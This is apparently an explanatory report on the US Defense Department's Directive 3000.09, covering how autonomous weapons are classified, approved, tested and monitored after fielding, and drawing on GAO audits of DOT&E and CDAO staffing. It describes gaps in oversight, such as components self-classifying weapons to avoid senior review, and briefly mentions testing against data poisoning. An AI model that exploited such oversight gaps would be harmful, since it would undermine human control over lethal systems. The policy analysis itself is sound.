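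Other offices may notice if a component misclassifies a weapon. The research under secretary and DOT&E oversee test standards for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the policy under secretary has general oversight of both. If a component calls a munition semi-autonomous but its test plan includes searching for targets, one of these offices could question the classification. But the directive sets out no procedure for overruling the component.

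Components also depend on what manufacturers tell them. Just Security warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Descriptions of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, differ widely. Its manufacturer says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described its use against retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, which led some analysts to consider it fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this.

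Self-classification therefore matters little for a weapon like the Phalanx, because anyone who knows its targets and purpose can check its category. It matters much more for a drone whose category depends on its operating orders, or on whether a group of targets is specific enough. A component under pressure to deliver quickly has a reason to choose the category that avoids senior review, and the working group may never learn of the choice.

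### The 2026 dispute over definitions

President Trump's order in June 2026 to update the directive gave critics of its definitions a chance to push for changes. Just Security argued in July that the Pentagon should keep the existing categories and tighten their terms. The glossary's examples suggest that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad a target group, but they don't show how broad a group can be. In the case of the scattered tank formation, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if the drones break the law.

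Clearer limits would make two components with similar drones more likely to classify them the same way. The Pentagon could specify, for example, how long an operator's selection remains valid after the targets scatter. A single time limit might suit a flotilla at sea better than tanks in a forest, so officials would probably need different rules for different settings.

In *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper published in June 2026, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argued that the Pentagon should treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. They drew on the war in Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions and a single attack by a small piloted drone can occupy three to six people. Armies use software to combine video with other intelligence, assign tasks and track the drones. Bondar and Mande expect such software to soon select targets and decide when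 to strike without an operator. Their definition of an autonomous weapon would include any "agent" that can select and engage targets, whether it is inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere.

Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026) summarised the problem as a directive that defines autonomous weapons by what the munition does. In their own, more careful account, Bondar and Mande acknowledge that the definition depends on the human role in targeting and blame the habit of applying it only to the drone or missile.

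The loitering munition shows what Bondar and Mande's proposal would add. If command software spots a tank in another drone's video, chooses the nearest munition and sends it the tank's position, the munition has not chosen anything. But a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only what an operator has selected, and the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. If no person selected the tank, the munition loses its exemption. The existing text therefore covers more of this problem than Bondar and Mande suggest. It doesn't settle whether anyone must submit the software itself, which might direct hundreds of weapons belonging to several services. Reviewing those weapons one at a time could miss a fault in the program that commands them all.

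Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a former adviser in the Pentagon's policy office, took the opposite view in October. *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, separates the decision to begin a military operation, the choice of targets during it, and the use of a weapon against them. Some militaries use AI to recommend targets, but people then decide whether to proceed and pass the targets to the weapons' operators. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that the software that recommends targets is not a weapon system. They also reject a simple division between autonomous and other weapons, and would ask how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging its targets.

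Their argument is convincing as long as a person really makes the decision between the recommendation and the attack. Bondar and Mande are mainly concerned with what happens when a person no longer makes that decision, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. But Bondar and Mande go too far when they say that the directive should cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include a program that only sorts intelligence reports, and the working group could face a huge number of cases. Such broad coverage would also be hard to reconcile with their call for the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster, since a substantial change to an approved program's algorithms could require another senior review.

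The difficult case in practice arises when an operator approves a long list of computer-generated targets in a few seconds. The directive's 2023 text sets no minimum time or level of scrutiny for selecting a target, so a component could still call the weapons semi-autonomous. The component could also class the software as something other than a weapon system, and the directive would not require it to record why.

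## What must be verified before a weapon is approved, and who verifies it?

Under Section 4 of the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon that needs senior review must meet seven conditions before formal development and another seven before fielding. Three officials must verify that the conditions are met at each stage. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs do so at both stages, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

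In this example, the Army wants to buy the loitering munition discussed earlier, which searches a valley for any tank of one model. The table groups the conditions for this weapon by subject.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force. | Equipment, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed them to do so, and to use the weapon lawfully and with care. Operators can understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch functions on and off. They have adequate training and guidance, and use them. |
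| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the time, area and other limits that the commander intends. Otherwise the weapon stops or asks an operator. | No separate condition |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned way of using the weapon account for this risk. | No separate condition |
| Safety and security | The design minimises the likelihood and consequences of failures, with protection against tampering and cyberattack. | The protections are in place, and so is a way to monitor changes that could cause failures. |
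| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, to a standard that reflects the harm a mistake could do. | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly. |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethics principles. | The use of AI in the weapon will follow them. |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review. | Lawyers have completed a legal review. |

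Human judgment accounts for three of the seven conditions before fielding, which is why the table has only five entries in that column.

### Before development: a design and a set of plans

At the first review, the munition may be little more than a prototype and drawings. To meet the condition on time and area, the Army could show that the software contains a map boundary and a clock, and that the munition will crash itself harmlessly when its time limit expires. The officials would also want to know what happens if jamming prevents the munition from reliably determining its position. The directive allows it to request more input from an operator, but if the jamming has also cut the radio link, the munition must break off the attack.

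The officials assess the risk to non-targets by considering the design together with how the Army plans to use it. Software that sometimes mistakes a combine harvester for a tank might be acceptable in an empty valley but unacceptable near a village at harvest time. The Army could improve the software or restrict its planned use, for example by requiring a reconnaissance flight before each launch. Under the directive, the officials measure this risk against what the commander and operator intend. The directive sets no fixed limit on civilian harm, although the lawyers must separately consider the law of war.

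Test plans must be more demanding when a mistake would do more damage. The main concern is an "unintended engagement", which means using force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The research under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains no figure.

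The Pentagon's five AI principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) are harder to check. They require, for instance, that people remain responsible for what AI does, that staff can audit how engineers built it, and that someone can shut down a deployed system that misbehaves. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the principles have "no clear and established standards for implementation, testing, or evaluation" in autonomous systems. An official can easily confirm that the Army has a plan for following them, but will find it much harder to judge whether the plan will work.

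### Before fielding: results

By the second review, the Army must have replaced most of its plans with evidence. Soldiers must have shown that they can use the finished munition with appropriate judgment, and engineers must have shown that they can correct its behaviour in good time. If the munition kept diving at burned-out tanks during trials, the Army would need to show how quickly it could retrain the software and load the new version.

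The second list has no separate condition for two subjects in the first, the limits on time and area and the risk to non-targets. The officials should still see evidence about time and area, because the directive's general policy requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon keeps within those limits. The risk to non-targets is covered less directly. Tests must reflect the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, and lawyers must check compliance with the law of war, but the second list does not require the officials to compare the risk to bystanders that they accepted on paper with the risk found in trials. The working group could request that comparison, and it would be sensible to include it in the file.

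The condition on AI principles hardly changes either. Before fielding, the officials still verify a prediction, namely that use of the AI "will be consistent" with the principles.

### Who does the verifying

The directive makes only the three officials at each stage responsible for verification, although they rely on other people's evidence.

Most of that evidence comes from the component. In this example, the Army and its contractors design the munition and check it against its specification. The Army's operational test agency runs the realistic trials. The Army also certifies that its operators have the necessary training and arranges the legal review in coordination with the Pentagon's General Counsel. DOT&E judges whether weapons under its oversight have met the standards for testing.

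The working group supports the officials as they review this material. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, this support is meant to ensure "system applicability, completeness, and readiness". In practice, that would mean checking that the weapon falls under the review process, that its file is complete, and that it is ready for a decision. The directive does not require the group to carry out tests or certify the results.

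The research under secretary's office oversees and evaluates developmental testing, so it probably knows the munition's early faults better than any other office in the Pentagon's leadership. But the research under secretary signs only before formal development, when few test results exist. The acquisition under secretary has taken over the third signature by the time the results arrive. The research office can still raise problems through its representative on the working group.

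Outside scrutiny also varies by weapon. The testing rules apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, but DOT&E evaluates only the programmes on its oversight list. If a cheap munition is not on the list, the officials might rely largely on the Army's own account of its trials. DOT&E may also soon have less capacity to evaluate the programmes that are on the list. The Arms Control Association reported in mid-2026 that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while a Senate committee wanted to make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies.

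### Keeping the exam questions secret

The most concrete safeguard for independent testing concerns data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems in realistic conditions, distinguishes four sets of data. Among them are a training set, which developers use to teach the software, and a validation set, which they use to adjust its settings. In this case, the training set might consist of thousands of pictures of tanks and other vehicles. Developers and testers also share a test set, so that both measure the finished software in the same way.

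Only the testers use the fourth set, and they must withhold it from the developers. It must share no examples with the other three. It should include both familiar and new situations, such as tanks under an unfamiliar kind of camouflage, and it can contain misleading inputs. If developers saw these pictures beforehand, they could tune the software to recognise them, and a high score would be weak evidence of how it would handle a tank it had not encountered before.

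Testers also need to know what the developers trained the system on, because otherwise they can't tell which situations are new to it. The manual makes the programme manager responsible for giving them access. However, the Department of Defense guidebook warns that companies may call key data proprietary and refuse to share it with government evaluators. The manual therefore calls for testers to help shape the contract, since the Army will have less leverage once it has signed.

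### What the testing rules demand

Section 3 of the directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change their behaviour to defeat the weapon. For the tank-hunting munition, a fair trial would include decoys, camouflage, jamming and false navigation signals. Testers must also check whether it can survive cyberattacks. The Department of Defense manual adds attacks on the AI itself, such as data poisoning, which means tampering with the data used to train or check the software.

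Building a realistic opponent for tests is difficult because potential enemies conceal their plans and try to mislead American observers, so testers have to work from uncertain intelligence. They can test the munition against the decoys they thought of, but an enemy may use others.

The directive also requires analysis of emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody designed. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that keeps learning while in use. After getting stuck on fallen branches, it might start avoiding all brown surfaces, and the change could be barely noticeable until the vehicle had to cross brown ground on a mission. Test results for such a system describe only how it behaved at the time of the test.

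Unexpected behaviour is hard to test for when nobody has clearly stated what the expected behaviour is. The same guidebook gives the example of engineers who write contradictory rules for a robot arm: it must not touch objects, and it must grasp a tool. If the engineers instead list the objects the arm should avoid, the arm may encounter one they didn't list. The guidebook says requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable, so a weapon could meet its written specification and still do something its commander would never have wanted.

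After the first round of operational trials, changes to the system need new checks to ensure that they have not weakened critical safety features. Some of the directive's rules for these checks depend on the system's "operating states". The munition might have separate states for flying to the valley, searching, tracking a tank and attacking. A matrix shows which states can follow which. If engineers add a state in which the munition waits for a second look before attacking, testers must study its behaviour in that state, as DOT&E directs. If engineers change the matrix, for example by letting the munition go straight from searching to attacking, DOT&E may require new operational trials of the whole weapon.

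Test methods are not yet mature for every kind of AI that a weapon might use. The Department of Defense manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train software on labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore suits a munition trained on labelled photographs to recognise tanks, but not a swarm that learned its tactics by playing millions of simulated battles. Section 3 of the directive still requires rigorous testing of such a swarm.

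### What a clean test record can prove

Simple statistics show how much testing is needed to support a reliability claim. The figures below are illustrative, because the directive sets neither a number of trials nor an acceptable failure rate.

Suppose the Army runs n independent trials and the munition never attacks the wrong object. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

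(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean trials, the Army could say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. To say with the same confidence that it is below 0.1 percent, the Army would need 3,000 clean trials.

With one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the Army would need roughly 475 trials to support the claim of "below 1 percent".

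Even after a successful result, the failure rate could be just under 1 percent, which would mean nearly 20 wrong attacks if the Army launched 2,000 of these munitions in a war. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the munition might hit and what the Army would otherwise use. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. It explicitly rules out reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything.

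### When the battlefield differs from the test range

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the attacks the munition will make in war. Neither assumption is safe.

If the Army flies the munition 300 times against the same five tanks, parked in the same places in the same weather, it has largely repeated one test. The Department of Defense guidebook makes this point too. No test programme can try every combination of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action that an autonomous system could face; the guidebook estimates that there could easily be billions to trillions of them.

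The bound can be invalid if wartime conditions differ from those in the trials. If all 300 trials take place in dry weather, a munition will pass every one if it never fails in dry weather, even if it mistakes a lorry for a tank in one of every five attacks in snow. If a tenth of its wartime attacks take place in snow, its overall failure rate will be 2 percent, twice the supposed upper limit. Running 3,000 dry trials would lower the calculated limit but would not reveal the failures in snow.

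An enemy makes the problem worse because, unlike the weather, it deliberately looks for a weapon's weaknesses. If enemy troops discover that a cheap sheet-metal decoy fools the munition, they will use such decoys widely. A situation that was rare in the trials then becomes common, and the overall failure rate rises towards the rate in the worst conditions.

Testers can choose combinations of conditions likely to reveal the most, instead of repeating easy ones. They can also use simulation to cover thousands of situations, then run a smaller number of live trials to check whether the simulation was right. But a million simulated runs without a failure establish a low failure rate only in the simulation. The guidebook recommends simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement.

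Engineers can also add a separate program that blocks unacceptable decisions, a technique called runtime assurance. According to the guidebook, if this program has been validated, testers need less evidence about the rest of the software. The technique would work well for enforcing the munition's map boundary, because a simple check can stop an attack outside the permitted area. It would be less useful for preventing the munition from mistaking lorries for tanks, since the blocking program may have no better way to tell them apart.

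The most practical answer may be to limit the approval. The guidebook describes certifying a system task by task and withholding certification where there is too little evidence. The officials could approve the munition for dry, open country and require the Army to run more trials before using it in snow. This fits the directive, which already ties an approval to particular missions, targets and surroundings.

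### What a reviewer can test about human judgment

The directive's central and most disputed requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment". Parts of it are quite testable. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to assess how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including outside the conditions it was built for. Testers must also assess whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm.

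Testers could show operators a map of the valley with tanks, lorries and tractors on it, ask which the munition would attack, and compare the answers with what it does. If the operators are regularly wrong, the Army would struggle to argue that they are exercising informed judgment when they launch the munition. Testers could also jam the link during an exercise and time how long the operators take to notice.

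These tests measure what people understand and can do, but they cannot establish how much human involvement is appropriate. A fully trained operator may predict the munition's behaviour well but be unable to recall it during the last ten minutes of its flight. Whether that is acceptable is a policy decision, which the directive leaves to the three officials.

The directive requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but it has no general rule that an operator must be able to recall a weapon after launch. Some accounts make it sound stricter. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), for example, claims that commanders and operators must in practice be able to intervene and override the system when necessary. The closest thing to a recall rule is the "governable" principle for AI, which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems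 that show unintended behaviour. The directive does not explain how this principle applies to an AI-guided missile that nobody can contact in flight, and the working group's lawyers and engineers might well disagree about it.

### A flexible standard, or no standard?

American officials have long defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately vague, because the right level of human judgment varies with the situation. In an August 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the government argued that this level can differ even between functions of the same weapon.

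American diplomats repeated the argument at the United Nations talks in Geneva in March 2026. More than 70 states supported a binding standard such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". It argued that the law already requires human judgment where it matters, that fixed rules would handicap forces against less scrupulous enemies, and that people remain accountable in any case. A system defending against incoming drones may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a crowded city.

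The examples are persuasive up to a point, because a rule strict enough for the city could make the drone defence useless. But critics object that such a flexible standard gives a reviewer nothing to measure. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The Lieber Institute commentary, though sympathetic to the American position, warns that the standard could become "more formal than substantive" without stronger safeguards. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues for meaningful human control at the Pentagon, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published a proposal for "mindful" control, based on deliberate and conscious judgment. A tester would have much the same difficulty with "meaningful" or "mindful" as with "appropriate".

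A minimum decision time would be easier for testers to measure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes one for operators, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. It argues that without at least a few seconds to think, the operator becomes a rubber stamp. But a few seconds may not be enough. The Lieber Institute describes Israeli operators in Gaza who spent about 20 seconds on each target recommended by a system called Lavender, and says they often served as little more than a rubber stamp. A minimum time also would not apply when a munition chooses which tank to hit, because no operator is considering that target.

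Another approach is to list the features that human judgment depends on. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) draws five from the work of the expert group in Geneva: a responsible chain of command, effects that people can anticipate, a mission that the weapon cannot significantly alter, a way to deactivate it in time, and a defined area of operation. JURIST suggests that a weapon lacking any of them could be beyond appropriate human supervision. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's text would require ways to supervise and stop a weapon, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

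A reviewer could check most of these features one by one. The tank-hunting munition has a defined area and a fixed mission, but it would fail a strict test of deactivation if jamming cut its link. The Army would then have to fit a better radio, use the munition only where it expects little jamming, or argue that breaking off the attack automatically is good enough. A checklist at least makes that argument explicit. But it may also rule out some useful weapons, such as a missile that flies too fast for anyone to recall, which is the kind of result the American delegation wants to avoid.

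The official defence is a reason not to set one level of judgment for all weapons, but it is not a reason against setting a definite level for each weapon the officials approve. For this munition, they could require the commander to study images of the valley less than 30 minutes old, draw the boundary personally, and be able to cancel the attack until the final dive. Testers could then measure whether soldiers manage this under pressure. The directive allows the officials to be that specific, but it does not require them to record which level of judgment they considered appropriate, or why.

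## Who monitors compliance once a weapon is in service?

Once three senior officials have approved a weapon for fielding, the working group has no duty to track it. Section 5 of the Department of Defense's 2023 directive does not require the group to monitor weapons in service, audit the components that own them, or investigate when a weapon attacks the wrong object.

The group can still influence how a weapon is monitored after fielding. Before fielding, the officials must verify that "a monitoring regime is in place" to identify changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. The group helps them with this check, so a member could object that, for example, the Army has no plan to keep the video from a munition's final dive. After fielding, the group will normally see the weapon again only if the Army or another component changes it so much that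 it needs a new senior review.

The directive sets no expiry date for an approval and no procedure for withdrawing one. The defence secretary can order a weapon out of service at any time, but nobody has to review the original approval at fixed intervals.

### Duties after fielding

Several offices share responsibility for monitoring weapons in service. Combatant commanders, listed in the last row of the table, are the senior officers who run American military operations in a region or a field such as cyber.

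| Office | Duty once a weapon is in service |
|---|---|
| Owning component | Monitor for changes to the design or surroundings that call for more testing. Test changes to the weapon. Periodically review training, tactics and doctrine. |
| DOT&E | Set standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding, and for how they monitor and assess their weapons. Coordinate with the component on monitoring. |
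| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Coordinate with the component and DOT&E on monitoring. |
| CDAO | Monitor and evaluate the AI in weapons, and their cybersecurity. Advise the defence secretary on both. |
| Under Secretary for Policy | Oversee policy on how the forces use these weapons. |
| Combatant commanders | Use weapons in line with their design, testing, operator training and approval. Get specific approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions from senior review. |

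The component does most of the monitoring. It must monitor the weapon whichever purchasing route it used, and whether or not DOT&E oversees the programme. This is practical because the Army has the maintenance records, the engineers and daily contact with the units that use its munitions. But it also means the Army looks for faults in a weapon it chose, paid for and recommended to the senior officials.

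The component's continuing duty also covers slightly less than the plan that officials check before fielding. The plan must cover changes in data inputs and in use, while the continuing duty mentions only changes to the design or the surroundings. If crews who trained to launch one munition at a time began launching 20 together, neither the design nor the surroundings would have changed. The combatant commander would have to keep such use consistent with the weapon's testing and approval, but may also have ordered it.

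DOT&E sets the standards for monitoring, and the programmes do the monitoring. DOT&E issued the 2024 DoD testing manual partly under Directive 3000.09, so it can expand the directive's brief wording into detailed procedures.

The CDAO's duty is the broadest, because the directive does not limit it to any stage of a weapon's life. The CDAO is also the only office explicitly required to advise the defence secretary on the results of its monitoring. However, the directive does not require components to send the CDAO their fault reports or combat data, so the office may depend on what they choose to share.

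The rule on modification matters most to combatant commanders when an exempt munition's software contains a search function that the Army has locked. A commander needs specific approval before their technicians unlock that function. The directive does not assign any office to check whether commanders comply. The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate almost anything in the department, but has no particular duty to monitor compliance with this rule.

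### How a fault would travel

Suppose crews launch 60 of the tank-hunting munitions from the previous section in a month, and three dive at flatbed lorries carrying long steel pipes. Seen from above, a pipe that sticks out over the cab looks like a gun barrel. The software is working as its engineers wrote it, but the attacks still count as failures because the directive's definition of failure includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

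The crews and their combatant commander could notice the fault first. The commander might stop launches near main roads the same day. The Army would probably hear about the fault from its own technicians or through other military rules, which cover accidents and suspected violations of the law of war. Directive 3000.09 itself does not require the commander to report the fault to the Army, the CDAO or the working group.

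The Army's programme office then has to decide whether the munition needs more testing. Testing is required only if the design or the surroundings have changed, and arguably neither has, because lorries were carrying pipes on those roads before the munition arrived. A careful office would count the difference between the test range and a real road as a change, but one under pressure could attribute the three attacks to bad luck.

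A simple calculation shows why the Army should take them seriously. Suppose the Army had relied on 300 clean trials to claim that fewer than 1 percent of launches would end in a wrong attack. If the true rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of three or more wrong attacks in 60 independent launches would be:

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ − 60(0.01)(0.99)⁵⁹ − 1,770(0.01)²(0.99)⁵⁸ ≈ 0.022

The three subtracted terms are the chances of no wrong attacks, exactly one, and exactly two. Bad luck is a poor explanation for a result with about a 2 percent chance, and the munition is probably doing worse in war than it did in trials. Sixty launches can reveal a problem that 300 trials missed, provided that somebody counts every wrong attack. If the crews had reported only one of the three, the Army would have seen nothing odd, because the chance of at least one wrong attack in 60 launches is about 45 percent.

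The Army has to coordinate its monitoring with DOT&E and the research under secretary. If the munition is on DOT&E's oversight list, a DOT&E staff member follows the programme and could ask for the data. If it is not, DOT&E's standards may still apply, but the office may have nobody who knows the weapon. Both DOT&E and the research under secretary have representatives on the working group who could mention the fault to the other members, though the directive doesn't require them to.

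If the CDAO heard about the lorries, it could examine the image-recognition software and advise the defence secretary. It does not have to share that advice with the group either.

Next, engineers retrain the software with pictures of lorries carrying pipes and test it again. The Army must then judge whether the new version differs substantially from the one that officials approved. If it does, the munition goes back to senior review and the working group sees it. But the Army could reasonably call the change a small correction, since the munition still targets the same tanks in the same valleys, and the group may then never learn of the fault. It may also never learn of it if the Army leaves the software alone and orders crews to keep away from main roads.

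Whether the group hears of a fault therefore depends more on the size of the repair than on the harm done. A fault that kills several drivers might never reach the group if it is easy to fix, while a harmless one could lead to a full review if it requires new algorithms.

It makes sense not to send the group every fault report, because its members work for other offices and could not keep up with the routine malfunctions of every weapon in service. But without any reports, they cannot learn whether their earlier advice was sound. If they accepted trials of one munition that included too few kinds of civilian vehicle, they might accept similar trials for the next.

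The Pentagon could fix much of this without amending the directive. The under secretary for policy can give the group "guidance and terms of reference as needed", and could use these to ask for a copy of each report on a mistaken attack. The group's unpublished charter may already contain something similar. Some lawmakers would go further and create reporting channels for operators.

### Fewer staff at DOT&E

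Two 2026 audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, give some idea of whether DOT&E and the CDAO have the means to carry out their monitoring duties. The audits describe the two offices' staffing and working practices, but do not measure how well the offices follow up faults in autonomous weapons. Neither audit examined the working group.

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate "non-statutory or redundant functions" and cut its civilian staff. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the order reduced the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. DOT&E's duty to set standards for monitoring autonomous weapons comes from the directive, not a statute, so an order like this puts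 it at risk. But the order did not cancel the directive, so the duty remained.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, shows that the office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026. The recovery was uneven. The programme that assesses cybersecurity went from 10 posts to 5 and back to 9. The section for land and expeditionary warfare, which would probably handle an Army munition, went from 19 to 4 and had regained only one. (GAO's table accounts for 89 posts before the cuts. The figure of 126 may include units that DOT&E closed.)

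One of the closed units dealt with strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times. Judging by its title, it probably worked on questions such as how to test AI. The action officers, who each follow particular weapon programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes, sometimes in unfamiliar fields. They pointed to a lack of expertise in electronic warfare, which is a worrying gap for autonomous weapons because electronic warfare includes jamming.

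GAO also found that a halt to work on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, and that a loss of secure rooms made it harder to oversee classified programmes. DOT&E relies on a data store that contractors manage at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre. The lost access matters for monitoring as well as for trials, because DOT&E sets standards for collecting data in the field and needs to be able to read the results.

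The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The drop may be less serious than it looks, because some programmes had finished testing, others had merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that it no longer needed to oversee some of the rest. The published totals do not show how many of the roughly 90 programmes that left the list involved autonomous weapons.

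The gap is wider on a faster purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition, which lets the services skip some of the usual steps. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of efforts on this route, but as of February 2026 its list included only 15 of roughly 110 active ones. Action officers warned GAO that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire testing.

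The services run trials of their own, so these figures do not mean that about 95 new weapons went untested. The figures also do not show how many of the efforts concern autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, a component must still test and monitor an autonomous weapon bought this way. But if DOT&E does not oversee the programme, the component might be the only organisation following the weapon's performance after fielding.

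Hegseth defended the wider policy of buying weapons faster in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers who wait years for a better weapon are also in danger. GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some of DOT&E's processes. But if the Pentagon tests weapons less before fielding them, more faults will first appear in use. Monitoring then becomes more important, and the reorganisation weakened the office that sets the standards for it.

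GAO concluded that the staff cuts limited the depth and breadth of DOT&E's oversight. It reported a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but did not identify any weapon that had. Much of the evidence on that risk comes from the action officers, who know the work best but also have an interest in restoring their office's staff.

The department gave technical comments on the draft, which GAO incorporated where appropriate. GAO asked Congress to consider whether DOT&E needs an explicit requirement to oversee middle-tier programmes, and whether the department needs its own store of test data. It made no formal recommendations. In June 2026 DOT&E was still analysing its workload and staffing in response to a congressional inquiry, and had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing.

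### Vacancies and unfinished work at the CDAO

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines what the Pentagon calls Responsible AI, its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. Officials told GAO that the CDAO division responsible for this work was meant to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust, through measures such as testing and monitoring, and to reduce policy barriers.

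A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the CDAO had filled three (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which quotes the audit at length, officials thought they were unlikely to fill the other seven while the CDAO restructured.

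The restructuring followed the CDAO's transfer to the research under secretary. The memo ordering the move, quoted in Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), presented it as a way to drive AI adoption. The move makes senior reviews awkward, and anyone at the CDAO who discovers a fault in a fielded weapon faces the same awkwardness.

Three people could not closely follow the AI in every American weapon, but the directive gives the monitoring duty to the CDAO as a whole, and people elsewhere in the office could do some of the work. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026 and said the true number was probably higher. Many of those uses have nothing to do with weapons, so the count is a poor guide to how many systems need close monitoring.

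In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI remained incomplete, which means the department had finished about 55 percent. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the department's targets of 56 percent by the end of fiscal 2024, 76 percent a year later and 84 percent by the end of fiscal 2026. The department was therefore just short of a target it should have met about 18 months earlier.

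The tasks vary, and the total does not show which concern weapons in service. The delay still affects the senior review, because an AI-enabled weapon must be consistent with this plan to win approval. The officials and the working group that supports them are therefore judging weapons against a plan that the department has not finished carrying out. Bureaucracy Times adds that the CDAO tracked completed tasks but had no measure of whether the plan was making AI more responsible in practice.

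The audit also covers the Responsible AI Working Council, which is separate from the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. Since 2021, the council has been the department's permanent forum for staff who deal with Responsible AI. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed the gap on competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI.

Officials from four components said they ran into problems during those months that collaboration could have helped with. Joint Staff officials had difficulty coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan, and Air Force officials struggled to learn what other components were doing. The council still has no charter that sets out its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. The lapse shows that a permanent staff body at the Pentagon can stop meeting for months when its members have other priorities, though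 it is not evidence that the autonomous weapons group has done so.

The closest evidence on in-service monitoring comes from a GAO survey in the summer of 2025, which asked ten Pentagon components about one use of AI each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents said the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, while three did not know. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks. GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, and not all of them were weapons, although they included automatic target recognition.

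Two survey responses help explain why monitoring is difficult. A Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the data about a weapon would be. An Air Force respondent said that companies' proprietary models provided too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A component may therefore see that a munition attacked a lorry but be unable to find out why.

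GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staff shortage. The department agreed to both recommendations by email. In late October 2026, GAO still listed both as open, with no completion date.

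## What is known about the reviews carried out so far?

Very little about the senior reviews is public. Up to 2022, Pentagon officials said no weapon had gone through one. In August 2023, an official said the process had started but was classified. Since then, no official appears to have said publicly how many weapons have entered review, how long the reviews took, or whether the senior officials refused any.

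### From "none" to "no comment"

In March 2019, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Breaking Defense later pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that the deputy secretary had waived the review for any that did.

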